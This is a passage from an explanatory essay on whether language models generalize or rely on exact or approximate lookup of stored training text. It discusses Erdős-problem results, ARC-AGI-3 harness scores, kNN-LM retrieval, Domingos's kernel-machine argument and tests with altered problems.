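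Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 did reasonably well at combining five skills, and concluded that it was probably combining skills in ways it had not seen in training. They used language models for most of the marking, which is a weakness because a marker might accept a text that mentioned a skill without using it.

In a later experiment, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), Zhao, Kaur and colleagues gave smaller models extra training on texts that combined up to three skills. The models then got better at combining four or five, including skills left out of the extra training. This is good evidence that the models learned something about combining skills in general, though their original training probably included the individual skills.

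### How much generated text is new?

Another approach is to count how many of the *n*-grams in a model's output never occur in its training text. An *n*-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens, so "the cat sat on the mat" contains four 3-grams.

*How Much Do Language Models Copy from Their Training Data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2023) compared text from GPT-2 and three smaller models with text written by people. The models' text was less novel than the human text in small-scale structure, such as which words went together, but at least as novel in larger structure, such as the overall form of sentences. The models still sometimes copied long passages from their training data, including some of more than 1,000 words.

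Merrill, Smith and Elazar (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, did a similar study of the Pythia models. For *n*-grams longer than four tokens, the models' text was less novel than human writing. Text was also less novel when it came from larger models or from methods that stuck more closely to the most probable tokens.

The results show that these models wrote a good deal of text they could not have copied whole, though they also copied more than one would expect from a person. But novelty is a poor measure of generalization, because a program that typed words at random would produce almost nothing but new *n*-grams. A machine could also produce long new sequences by joining short stored phrases. New text is evidence against lookup only if it is a good response to a prompt, which counting *n*-grams does not test.

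Models that generalize can still do better on familiar material. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, found that models usually match a verb to its subject even when other words come between them. In a sentence about a girl "who had three dogs", for instance, they tend to prefer "plays" to "play" as the main verb. But accuracy falls for less common examples and varies with the particular nouns and verbs. Chang and Bergen suggest that models may learn many grammatical rules mainly from memorized examples.

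### Problems that nobody had solved

All these experiments used models that are now old. Much of the recent evidence comes from unsolved problems in mathematics. If a problem really is unsolved, there is no published solution for a model to retrieve, but it can be surprisingly hard to confirm that nobody has solved it.

Many of the problems come from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed hundreds. Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, keeps a public list that marks each as open or solved. "Open" roughly means that at least one mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and not found one. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that the literature already contained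 solutions to all ten.

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a research system built on Google's Gemini, on 700 problems marked open. Mathematicians then graded 200 candidate solutions. They found that 137 were wrong, and that another 50 were correct but answered a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended. The remaining 13 fell into four groups:

| What Aletheia produced | Problems |
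|---|---|
| A reference to a solution already in the literature | 5 |
| A correct solution, but people later found an earlier one | 3 |
| An apparently new solution to part of a problem | 3 |
| An apparently new solution to a whole problem | 2 |

The three rediscoveries are the hardest to interpret. Aletheia's reasoning logs showed no sign that it had taken the answers directly from the earlier solutions, but Gemini might have absorbed them in training, a risk Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". One of the three, problem 1089, had been answered by an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem. Scientific American credits Gemini with finding the remark, but Feng and colleagues report that people found it after Aletheia produced a solution. If the model did draw on the remark, it still had to connect the remark to a question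 the paper never mentioned, which an exact lookup table could not do.

The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five as the team and outside experts searched the literature. Feng and colleagues think it quite likely that people had also found the remaining five but never published them because they seemed unimportant. An unpublished solution could not have been in the training text, although a published theorem might have included it as a special case.

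An existing solution is less likely to have been overlooked in a new set of problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes 68 conjectures that Bloom chose from the problems still open in August 2026. He looked for the most interesting and difficult ones, which would merit a paper in a leading journal if a person solved them. Mathematicians had studied most of them intensively for decades, so a published solution would probably have attracted attention.

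A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It had one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It could run Lean to check its work and consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but it had no internet access.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

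One of Astra's two solutions was to problem 126, which concerns the primes that divide at least one sum of two different members of a set of *n* whole numbers. For the set 1, 2, 3, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, and the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that the number of these primes grows at least as fast as log *n*, and Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of *n*. The other solution disproved problem 74, a conjecture about colouring infinite networks.

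If nobody had written a proof, a table of the training text could not contain it, so exact lookup would produce no successes. Even a low success rate is therefore evidence against exact lookup. The 66 failures are only weak evidence for it, since mathematicians had failed on those problems too.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports that Astra raised its total to five solutions in further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. These attempts brought the cost to more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main run, and do not count towards Astra's score. One of the extra solutions disproved a conjecture that Erdős had worked on since 1931.

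Astra's repeated attempts at the same problems give another reason to doubt that it was reciting. It solved problem 126 four times, and Adamczewski and Bloom think the four proofs contain three distinct arguments. They also count three distinct arguments among its six disproofs of problem 74. If Astra had been reciting a single stored proof for each problem, its answers would presumably have been much the same each time. They stress that they compared the proofs only superficially.

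The test will become less useful as solutions enter the training text of new models. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The training text of every model Epoch AI had evaluated ended by June 2026, before the first of these solutions.

Even if Astra put together stored fragments of proofs and used Lean to discard the combinations that failed, as a sceptic might say, something would still have to select promising combinations. A stored list of complete proofs cannot make that selection, and blind trial and error would not get far, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the length of the proof.

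But a new proof can rely heavily on old methods. Feng and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to three Erdős problems seem to have been inspired by earlier work of the mathematician Carl Pomerance. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart. MAA's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem* notes that the model used ideas that mathematicians had already explored, and credits it with taking seriously the possibility that Erdős was wrong.

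Other solutions seem more original. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a solution that GPT-5.4 Pro produced from a single prompt, apparently by a method new to problems of that kind. Quanta Magazine describes another AI proof that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. The model could still have learned that branch from its training text. Adamczewski and Bloom say that experts may need a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of existing work. Exact lookup could not have produced either the new idea or the repackaging, because human mathematicians had not written down the finished proof.

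### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the coloured-grid puzzles, tests whether a model can learn a new game by playing it. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

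*ARC-AGI-3* describes a set of games that its designers tried to make unlike existing video games and unlike one another. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs combined. They also ran random players for a million steps to check that players were unlikely to win by luck after the first level. People who had never seen the games could solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026, according to the paper.

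ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra on unpublished games, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes information between the game and the model. Scores depend on whether a player finishes and how many actions it takes.

A game involves many separate requests to the model, and the harness determines what carries over from one to the next. With the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so the model can keep using them. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

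The choice of harness mattered more than how much reasoning the model did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". The article also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent in the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent. OpenAI had already reported, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that retaining reasoning and condensing histories greatly improved Sol's results too.

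Both of Astra's scores are far too high for exact lookup if the games were new to it. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels when run with the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting. Its notes also suggest that it was working out the games as it played. They recorded the positions of objects, the effect of each control and plans for the next few moves, in a compact notation that Astra invented.

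It is harder to know how new the games were. Commercial models run on their makers' computers, so testing a model reveals the private games to the company that made it. A company could also generate millions of similar games and train a model on them. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the earlier grid puzzles, and that models then needed less reasoning to solve puzzles they had not seen. Astra's scores would not distinguish a model that can learn almost any simple game from one that had practised on many games of the same kind.

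## Could a model be finding approximate matches in stored text?

A model trained on millions of small games might handle a new one by finding a similar game and reusing what worked there. The counting argument and most of the tests on new prompts concern exact lookup, so a sceptic can concede that the model doesn't do exact lookup and still claim that it relies on stored text. A table needs far fewer entries if it can also answer prompts that resemble them.

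### Fuzzy tables and approximate retrieval

Yetman illustrates the idea with two imaginary programs that translate English into French. The first is an exact table that pairs "cat" with "chat" and "kitten" with "chaton". It can't translate "kitty" because it has no entry for that word. The second program compares words by their pairs of neighbouring letters. "Kitten" contains *ki*, *it*, *tt*, *te* and *en*, and "kitty" contains *ki*, *it*, *tt* and *ty*. "Kitty" shares three pairs with "kitten" and none with "cat", so the program outputs "chaton", a reasonable translation of a word it has never stored.

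Yetman credits Walid Saba with suggesting that language models resemble fuzzy hash tables. A hash table does a quick calculation on each input to determine which of many "buckets" to look in. In an ordinary hash table, two inputs that differ by one letter usually end up in unrelated buckets. A fuzzy hash table puts inputs with shared features in the same bucket and gives them similar outputs.

The success with "kitty" is partly luck. "Mitten" shares four letter pairs with "kitten", one more than "kitty" does, so the same program would translate "mitten" as "chaton" too.

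In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati defends a looser version. He argues that a database retrieves its contents exactly, but a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, which he calls approximate retrieval. He thinks this explains why models can seem creative and why they make things up. They mix and match so readily that they have almost as much trouble as people do memorizing anything exactly.

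Kambhampati also calls language models "n-gram models on steroids", and describes GPT-3.5 as roughly a 3001-gram model because it predicts each token from about 3,000 earlier ones. That correctly describes the model's input and output. But an *n*-gram model is normally a table of counts, like the Markov chains that Lotfi and colleagues compared with GPT-2, and almost none of the possible 3,000-token sequences has ever occurred. The comparison doesn't explain how a language model makes a sensible prediction for a sequence with no counts.

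One common answer is that models interpolate, meaning they estimate a value from known values on either side of it, as when someone guesses the temperature at one o'clock from readings at noon and two. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that language models "work via memorization and interpolation", which is useful for known tasks but not for adapting to novelty. Millière and Buckner, by contrast, suggest that interpolating between vectors may explain why neural networks generalize so flexibly, often better than systems built from explicit rules. Interpolation can be a weakness or a strength, depending on which inputs the system places close together.

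### How many entries would it take?

Suppose that prompts differ along *d* independent dimensions, each scaled from 0 to 1, and that one entry can serve every prompt in a stretch 0.1 long in each dimension. The table then needs 10 entries for one dimension, 100 for two, and 10^*d* for *d*. The trillion-parameter model in the storage comparison had room for about 4 billion answers, which is enough for nine dimensions but not ten. If each entry reached 0.1 in both directions, it would cover a stretch 0.2 long. The table would then need 5^*d* entries, and the same storage would be enough for thirteen dimensions.

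Prompts surely differ in more than thirteen ways, but most of the differences don't affect the answer. If someone asks for the boiling point of water, the answer depends on their altitude but not on their politeness or spelling. Approximate lookup can therefore work with a manageable table only if its measure of similarity ignores most differences between prompts and keeps the few that change the answer.

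The calculation also assumes that prompts are spread evenly through the space. Real prompts cluster, so a table could cover only the crowded regions, but it would then do badly on unusual prompts.

For some tasks, such as adding two ten-digit numbers, no measure of similarity helps. Changing any one of the twenty digits changes the total, so the same stored answer can serve two sums only if their totals are equal. To find the right entry, the machine would have to work out which sums have the same total as the one in the prompt. The obvious way to do that is to add the numbers, which would make the lookup unnecessary.

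Small adjustments to the stored answer sometimes help. If the answer has blanks for people's names, the machine can copy the names from the prompt, so the same answer works for a question about Ann or Bob. It can't fill in a total this way, because the total isn't in the prompt.

### Matching by wording

Shared wording is the simplest measure of similarity. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a lookup system that uses 5 trillion tokens of text and no neural network. To predict the next token, the system finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the prompt that also occurs in its text, and counts which token followed each occurrence. Its index sorts every position in the text by the tokens that follow it, so the system can find a phrase much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary.

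For their main test, Liu and colleagues used 360 billion tokens, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test passages. The system gave the correct next token a probability above one half 47 per cent of the time. An older kind of *n*-gram model, which looks at only the last four tokens, did so 29 per cent of the time. When the system could match at least fifteen tokens, its success rate was above 75 per cent.

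Nearly half of the tokens people write can be predicted from the longest matching passage in a large enough collection of text, which is impressive for a program that only matches strings. But many of the correct predictions were easy, such as the later parts of "hippopotamus", the "in" of "born in", or the rest of a name that had already begun. The program was not very good at recalling facts, for instance when it had to produce the first token of a name.

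It would also be very bad at answering questions. It matches backwards from the end of the prompt, and the typical match in the test was only six tokens long. Two long questions that ended in the same six words would get the same prediction if no longer match existed. And once a match occurs in only one place in the library, the system has to copy that passage to the end of the document, because each token it adds makes a longer string that also matches only there.

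A language model also could not contain such an index of its training text. The index is three and a half times the size of the text, and a model has room for only a small part of the text.

More flexible matching comes closer to what models do. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, considered rules that use up to seven of the most recent tokens and can keep each one, drop it or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. For example, given "the tired dog", one rule counts which words follow "the [any word] dog" in the training text. Nguyen trained a 160-million-parameter model on simple children's stories. For each of its predictions on 100 new stories, he looked for the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's.

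| Rules available | Agreement with the model's top choice |
|---|---|
| One fixed procedure: use the longest match, up to seven tokens | 56.7% |
| Any match of up to seven final tokens | 65.6% |
| The same, with the option of dropping tokens | 71.1% |
| The same, with the option of wildcards | 78.0% |

The last figure rises to 79 per cent under another measure of closeness. The corresponding figure for a larger model trained on Wikipedia was 68 per cent.

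Only the first row of the table describes a program that could make predictions by itself. In the other rows, Nguyen picked the best rule for each prediction after seeing what the model had predicted. Some of the gain in those rows comes from richer rules, but some comes from choosing the rule afterward. Nguyen stresses that the rules describe the model's predictions and don't explain them, because his account gives no way to tell in advance which rule will apply.

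He also found that during training, the model's predictions first came to resemble rules that use a few tokens, then moved away from those towards rules that use six or seven. He thinks it is clear that leading models go well beyond such rules. A request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics requires more than matching tokens, though he speculates that models might apply similar rules to categories of words.

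### Matching by a learned measure

"Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" have little wording in common, yet the same book titles could follow either. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, use this example to introduce a lookup system that does not depend on shared wording. They called it kNN-LM, for "*k* nearest neighbours language model", and it works like this:

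1. A trained language model reads a large collection of text. At each point, the system stores the vector that the model computes for the preceding text, together with the token that came next.
2. When a new prompt arrives, the model computes a vector for it in the same way.
3. The system finds the 1,024 stored vectors closest to the new one and collects the tokens that followed them. Closer vectors count for much more.
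4. It mixes the resulting probabilities with the model's own. In the main experiment, the best mixture gave the retrieved tokens a weight of one quarter.

Khandelwal and colleagues measured the effect of retrieval by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty about what comes next. Letting a model retrieve from its own training text, 103 million tokens of Wikipedia, reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. In another experiment, they trained a model on 100 million tokens and let it retrieve from about 3 billion. Its perplexity was 13.73, compared with 15.17 for a model trained on all 3 billion tokens without retrieval.

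One example shows the system at its best. It had to predict the word after "a significant impact on the" in a passage about a New Zealand rugby team that Joseph Warbrick had organized. Many stored passages contained "impact on the", followed by words such as "district" and "game". The system gave almost all the weight to a sentence about Warbrick's own "lasting impact on the development", and "development" was the correct word.

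These experiments are the best evidence that approximate lookup can do much of what a language model does, but the measure of similarity came from a trained neural network. When Khandelwal and colleagues replaced the retrieval system with ordinary *n*-gram matching, perplexity fell by only 0.2.

They also tried making a network memorize the text. They removed dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage memorization, and trained the network until it could predict every token in its training text. Its perplexity on new text was 28.59, compared with 17.96 for the normal model. Mixing its predictions with the normal model's lowered perplexity by only 0.1, while retrieval lowered it by 1.9. They suggest that memorizing everything had made the network's vectors less useful for judging similarity. If so, lookup with a learned similarity measure works because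 the network learned which contexts are alike through something other than memorization.

Retrieval may not account for most of the improvement. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that combining vectors from two parts of the same network recovered 55 per cent of the improvement without retrieving anything. It also reports that a faster search that sometimes misses the closest vectors generalized better than an exact search, which would be surprising if the improvement came from finding the best stored match.

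Each vector in Khandelwal and colleagues' system had 1,024 numbers. If contexts were spread evenly through a space with that many dimensions, an entry that stretched across 90 per cent of every dimension would cover only 0.9^1024 of the space. By the coverage bound, a table would then need more than 10^46 entries, but the system worked with 103 million. The network must therefore have put contexts with similar continuations close together, leaving most of the space empty.

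### What retrieval did not improve

Better prediction of the next token does not necessarily lead to better answers. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) added the same kind of retrieval to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One store held 610 million tokens from Wikipedia, news and reviews, and another held 200 million from mathematics textbooks. Each store improved predictions of text on its own subject. Retrieval also helped a little on tasks such as deciding whether a review was favourable.

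Retrieval rarely helped with reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, Llama 2's score fell from 14.8 per cent to 13.5 with the textbook store and to 12.1 with the general one. Geng and colleagues conclude that retrieval hurts reasoning, but it seems safer to say that it didn't help, because most of the falls were smaller than these, often less than a point, and a few scores rose.

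Some questions needed two facts from different places, and a passage that closely resembles half of such a question can still give the wrong answer. One question asked for an actor who had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and made a guest appearance in *Twin Peaks*. The system retrieved actors from *Stargate SG-1* without checking whether they had appeared in *Twin Peaks*.

Geng and colleagues then made sure that the correct answer was always among the retrieved tokens. Accuracy on a set of science questions rose from 56 to 96 per cent. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, it rose only from 25 to 50 per cent, so the system still got half of those questions wrong even though the correct answer had been retrieved.

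This evidence is about adding a table to a model, and doesn't directly show what happens inside the model itself. A sceptic could say that the models were already retrieving as much as they usefully could from their parameters, but those parameters could not have held a complete store of this kind. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, for example, has room for only about one in every 2,000 of its training tokens.

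### Where does the measure of similarity come from?

In Yetman's example, the programmer chose to compare letter pairs, but a language model's measure of similarity develops in training. This happens because a network predicts text better if it responds similarly to contexts with similar continuations.

Earlier, simpler systems already did this for single words. They learned a vector for each word by predicting which words appear near which others. Millière and Buckner give the example of "age" and "epoch", whose vectors move closer together in training, while those for "age" and "coffee" move apart. The vectors can also capture relations between words. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the result is close to "queen". The systems learned these similarities from how people use the words, without being given a list of synonyms or royal titles.

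Approximate lookup itself requires a form of generalization, which weakens it as an objection. To work on prompts that aren't stored, a similarity measure has to distinguish the differences that matter from those that don't in sentences nobody has compared before. A sceptic who relies on a learned measure therefore concedes that the model generalizes at least this much. Yetman goes further and argues that the buckets in a fuzzy table are themselves representations of the input. The sceptic can still maintain that the generalization is shallow and that the model does little more than copy from the similar cases it finds.

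### Are all trained networks similarity machines?

A mathematical argument by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos seems to support the sceptic. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), he argued that networks trained in the standard way are approximately equivalent to kernel machines, which memorize their training examples and compare new inputs with them. A kernel machine gives each stored example a fixed weight, multiplies the weight by the example's similarity to the new input, and adds up the results. The function that measures similarity is called the kernel.

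Let *y*(*x*) be the network's output for input *x*, and let ∇*y*(*x*) be the list of numbers measuring how much the output would change if each parameter changed slightly.

1. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on each example *x*ᵢ. If *e*ᵢ is the size and direction of the correction that example *i* calls for, the parameters move by the sum of *e*ᵢ∇*y*(*x*ᵢ) over all the examples.
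2. This also changes the output for a new input *x*. The change due to example *i* is *e*ᵢ multiplied by ∇*y*(*x*)·∇*y*(*x*ᵢ), where the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up.
3. Adding these changes over the whole of training gives the final output for *x*. It equals the output before training plus one contribution from each training example.

Domingos treats the dot product in the second step, added up over training, as the similarity between *x* and *x*ᵢ.

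The argument assumes that training uses all the examples at once and takes infinitely small steps. Real training uses small batches and larger steps, and usually a more complicated rule for adjusting the parameters. This mismatch is probably not a serious weakness. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) derived a version for steps of ordinary size and checked it on real networks.

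A bigger difficulty, as Domingos acknowledges, is that the weights in his formula depend on the new input, whereas an ordinary kernel machine fixes each example's weight in advance. The weights in his formula vary because each one averages the corrections made at different stages of training, and different stages matter for different inputs.

"Similarity" is also a misleading name for the dot product. For example, a model might compute *y* = *wx* with a single parameter *w* that starts at zero. Training it on one example, with input 2 and correct output 6, moves *w* to 3. The model then outputs 15 for an input of 5 and 1,500 for an input of 500. All the assumptions can hold here, so the model is a kernel machine with one stored example. Its kernel is the product of the two inputs, so the "similarity" of 500 to 2 is 1,000, while the similarity of 2 to itself is 4.

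This model has learned to multiply by three, and it gives correct answers for inputs far from its only training example. The coverage bound doesn't apply to it, since one example is enough for every possible input. Domingos's result is that training examples determine what a network learns, and it includes a formula for their contributions. It applies both to networks that learn a general rule and to those that memorize, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

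### Familiar answers to altered questions

If a model answers by finding approximate matches in stored text, its errors should follow two patterns. Its performance should get worse as prompts get further from common examples, because the nearest stored entry will be less suitable. And if a prompt closely resembles a familiar one but has a different answer, the model should tend to give the familiar answer. The second pattern is a more useful test, since almost anything that learns from examples does worse on kinds it has rarely encountered.

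McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found a clear effect of familiarity in *Embers of Autoregression*. One task was to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places through the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51 per cent of the time when the decoded message was a probable sequence of words but only 13 per cent when it was improbable, even though the decoding procedure is the same in both cases.

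Lookup would produce this pattern, but so would a decoder that makes mistakes and uses its expectations to repair them. People reading bad handwriting do much the same and are also more likely to misread an unexpected word. McCoy and colleagues attribute the effect to models learning by predicting probable text, which doesn't require them to store the messages.

In 2024 they repeated the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. It did far better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still more accurate, and wrote out less reasoning, when the task or the answer was common.

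*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Wu, Qiu and colleagues, tested language models on familiar tasks with changed rules. One task was addition in base nine, where the digits stop at 8 and "10" means nine, so 27 plus 62 is 100 instead of the 89 it would be in base ten. GPT-4 was almost perfect at adding two-digit numbers in base ten and much worse in base nine. It still mostly did better than chance on the altered tasks, which suggests some general ability alongside a strong reliance on the usual versions.

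Kambhampati's group tested GPT-4 on Blocks World, in which a planner has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 30 per cent of the problems. Its performance plummeted when the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions but kept the structure of the problems, a change that made no difference to ordinary planning software. In a 2024 follow-up by Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, o1-preview solved about 98 per cent of the standard problems and 53 per cent of a disguised set. A system that retrieved plans by matching the wording of problems should have failed nearly all the disguised ones, while a system that responded only to structure should have done equally well on both sets.

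Kambhampati also says that if extra training on planning problems improved a model's plans, it would only have turned planning into approximate retrieval. This claim is harder to test because, taken alone, it would let him explain any improvement as better retrieval. The disguised problems are valuable because their results could contradict his view.

The best-known tests of altered problems come from *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), in which Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned GSM8K questions into templates and varied the names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the variants, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The drop was small for the strongest models. Adding an irrelevant remark had a much larger effect, cutting some models' scores by up to 65 per cent. In a problem about counting kiwis, for instance, a remark that five of them were smaller than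 average led models to subtract five.

The kiwi mistake looks like it comes from a stored pattern in which every number is used. It could also come from a reasonable assumption that people write problems without irrelevant numbers. Schoolchildren often make the same mistake because teachers seldom include numbers that don't matter.

Reasoning models still made errors of this kind in 2025. *MATH-Perturb*, by Huang, Guo and colleagues, altered competition problems so that the original solution method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy, and some models applied the old method without checking that it still worked. *Recitation over Reasoning*, by Yan, Xu and colleagues, changed a phrase or a condition in elementary problems and reported losses of up to 60 per cent for o1 and DeepSeek-R1. These models are several generations behind GPT-6 Astra, so the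 size of their losses is a poor guide to current systems.

Language models from GPT-4 to those of early 2025 seem to share a tendency to fall back on the familiar version of a task, though it weakened as the models improved. Approximate lookup explains this tendency well, but it has more trouble explaining the models' successes, particularly when they solve half of the disguised planning problems.

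Other explanations fit the failures too. The altered problems in *MATH-Perturb* were often harder than the originals, so a model might have done worse on them even if it had never seen the originals. Chang and Bergen describe many of language models' weaknesses as learned patterns that the models apply too widely or not widely enough. Applying a pattern too widely doesn't require stored answers. A child who says "goed" for "went" has applied a learned rule to the wrong verb.

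A better test would compare an altered version of a famous problem with an unfamiliar problem of the same difficulty. If the model uses approximate lookup, it should make more errors on the altered problem, which closely resembles a stored problem with a different answer. But people also make errors like this. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. A model that made such errors would be retrieving answers in those cases, but it might still work out its answers in others.

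## When does a set of small lookup tables amount to computation?

A table of every sum of two ten-digit numbers needs 10^20 rows, one for each pair. A child can add the same numbers using a table with 200 rows. Each row matches two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 with a digit to write down and a carry to pass on. Ten choices for each digit and two for the carry make 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 rows.

To add 478 and 356, the child starts with the column on the right:

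1. The row for 8, 6 and no carry says to write 4 and carry 1.
2. The row for 7, 5 and a carry of 1 says to write 3 and carry 1.
3. The row for 4, 3 and a carry of 1 says to write 8 and carry nothing.

The answer is 834. Every step was a lookup, and the child doesn't need to know why the method works. Yet the same 200 rows give the sum of any two whole numbers, however long. The counting argument rules out the first table, which is far too big for any language model to store, but not the second, which takes up about a thousand bits.

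To add numbers using the rows, the child also has to work through the columns in order, remember the carry and stop at the end, but the instructions for this are short and never change.

All digital computers can be described as combinations of small lookup tables. An AND gate, a basic part of a computer chip, behaves like a table with four rows. The Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. For each combination of current state and symbol read, the table gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and a new state. A computer program can therefore do more than look things up, even though each of its parts does only that.

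Block's conversation machine also makes one lookup after another, since each remark takes it one branch further down its tree. But each branch is used at only one point in one conversation, whereas the row for 8, 6 and no carry is used in an enormous number of sums. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi argues that this kind of reuse is what distinguishes an algorithm from a lookup table.

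Reuse can be very simple. A red circle can be described using separate lists of shapes and colours. The entry for "red" works with every shape, but neither lookup affects the other. When numbers are added column by column, however, the carry from one column changes the answer in the next. A child who ignored the carries would get 724 for 478 plus 356, instead of 834.

### Writing down the steps

A language model also applies one function repeatedly, once for each new token. Its earlier output becomes part of its input, so it can write out intermediate steps and use them later.

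Choi compares this to a man with a scratchpad who can only add single digits and carry. To multiply 3 by 4, he keeps a running total and a counter, adding 3 to the total and 1 to the counter until the counter reaches 4. He can multiply 34 by 27 with a longer version of the procedure. Harder problems use more paper, but the rules in his head stay the same. In a language model, the parameters correspond to the rules, and the context (the text the model can take into account) corresponds to the paper.

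The scratchpad matters because a single pass through a model's layers has a fixed number of steps. Choi argues that a program without a loop can only handle inputs up to a size set by its own length. A model can loop by writing down steps and rereading them.

The man could also memorize the multiplication table. He would then look up 3 times 4 but still work out 34 times 27 from a few stored products. Memorizing makes him faster, and his method still works on numbers he has never seen. Finding memorized facts in a model therefore doesn't show that it has memorized its answers to longer problems.

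Written steps don't prove that a model is computing. Block's programmers could have stored a page of long division, including the intermediate steps, for the machine to type out. A better test is to change a digit in one of those steps and see whether the later steps change to match.

### Does approximate lookup involve representation?

Yetman thinks the important contrast is between lookup and representation, in which a system uses an internal state as a stand-in for something else. He holds that a system's internal state *R* represents a feature *z* if it meets four conditions:

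- **Information.** Knowing *R* reduces uncertainty about *z*. In symbols, *H*(*z*) − *H*(*z*|*R*) is greater than zero, where *H*(*z*) is the average surprise at learning *z* and *H*(*z*|*R*) is the average surprise for someone who already knows *R*.
- **Exploitability.** The system can use that information, so that what it does about *z* can depend on *R*.
- **Behaviour.** Using the information enables robust behaviour related to *z*, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances.
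- **Role.** *R* is one of the causes of that behaviour.

He thinks the four conditions together are enough for representation, and leaves open whether all of them are necessary. His example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink the printer used. A driver's route depends only on what the map shows about the streets, so for the driver the map represents the streets and not the ink.

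The small 1 that a child writes above a column also seems to meet all four conditions. It carries the information that the previous column came to ten or more. The child can use that information, it helps her add numbers of any length, and erasing the 1 would change her answer. A process that consists entirely of lookups can therefore contain representations.

Yetman makes a similar point about fuzzy hash tables, which sort similar inputs into the same bucket. The bucket for "kitty" carries information about how the word is spelled, and the program uses that information to choose a translation. He concludes that the buckets are plausibly learned representations, so approximate lookup is one way representation can work rather than a rival explanation.

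He gives a similar reply to the writer Ted Chiang, who compared ChatGPT to a "blurry JPEG" of the web, a compressed copy that has lost detail. Yetman answers that compression may be how models come to form representations. In the addition example, the 200 rows and the instructions for using them greatly compress the 10^20-row table without losing any information.

A sceptic could rightly answer that the program still does only shallow matching, even though Yetman has justified calling the bucket a representation. The bucket represents spelling, so the program still translates "mitten" as "chaton". Yetman takes no position on whether language models represent the world or only features of text.

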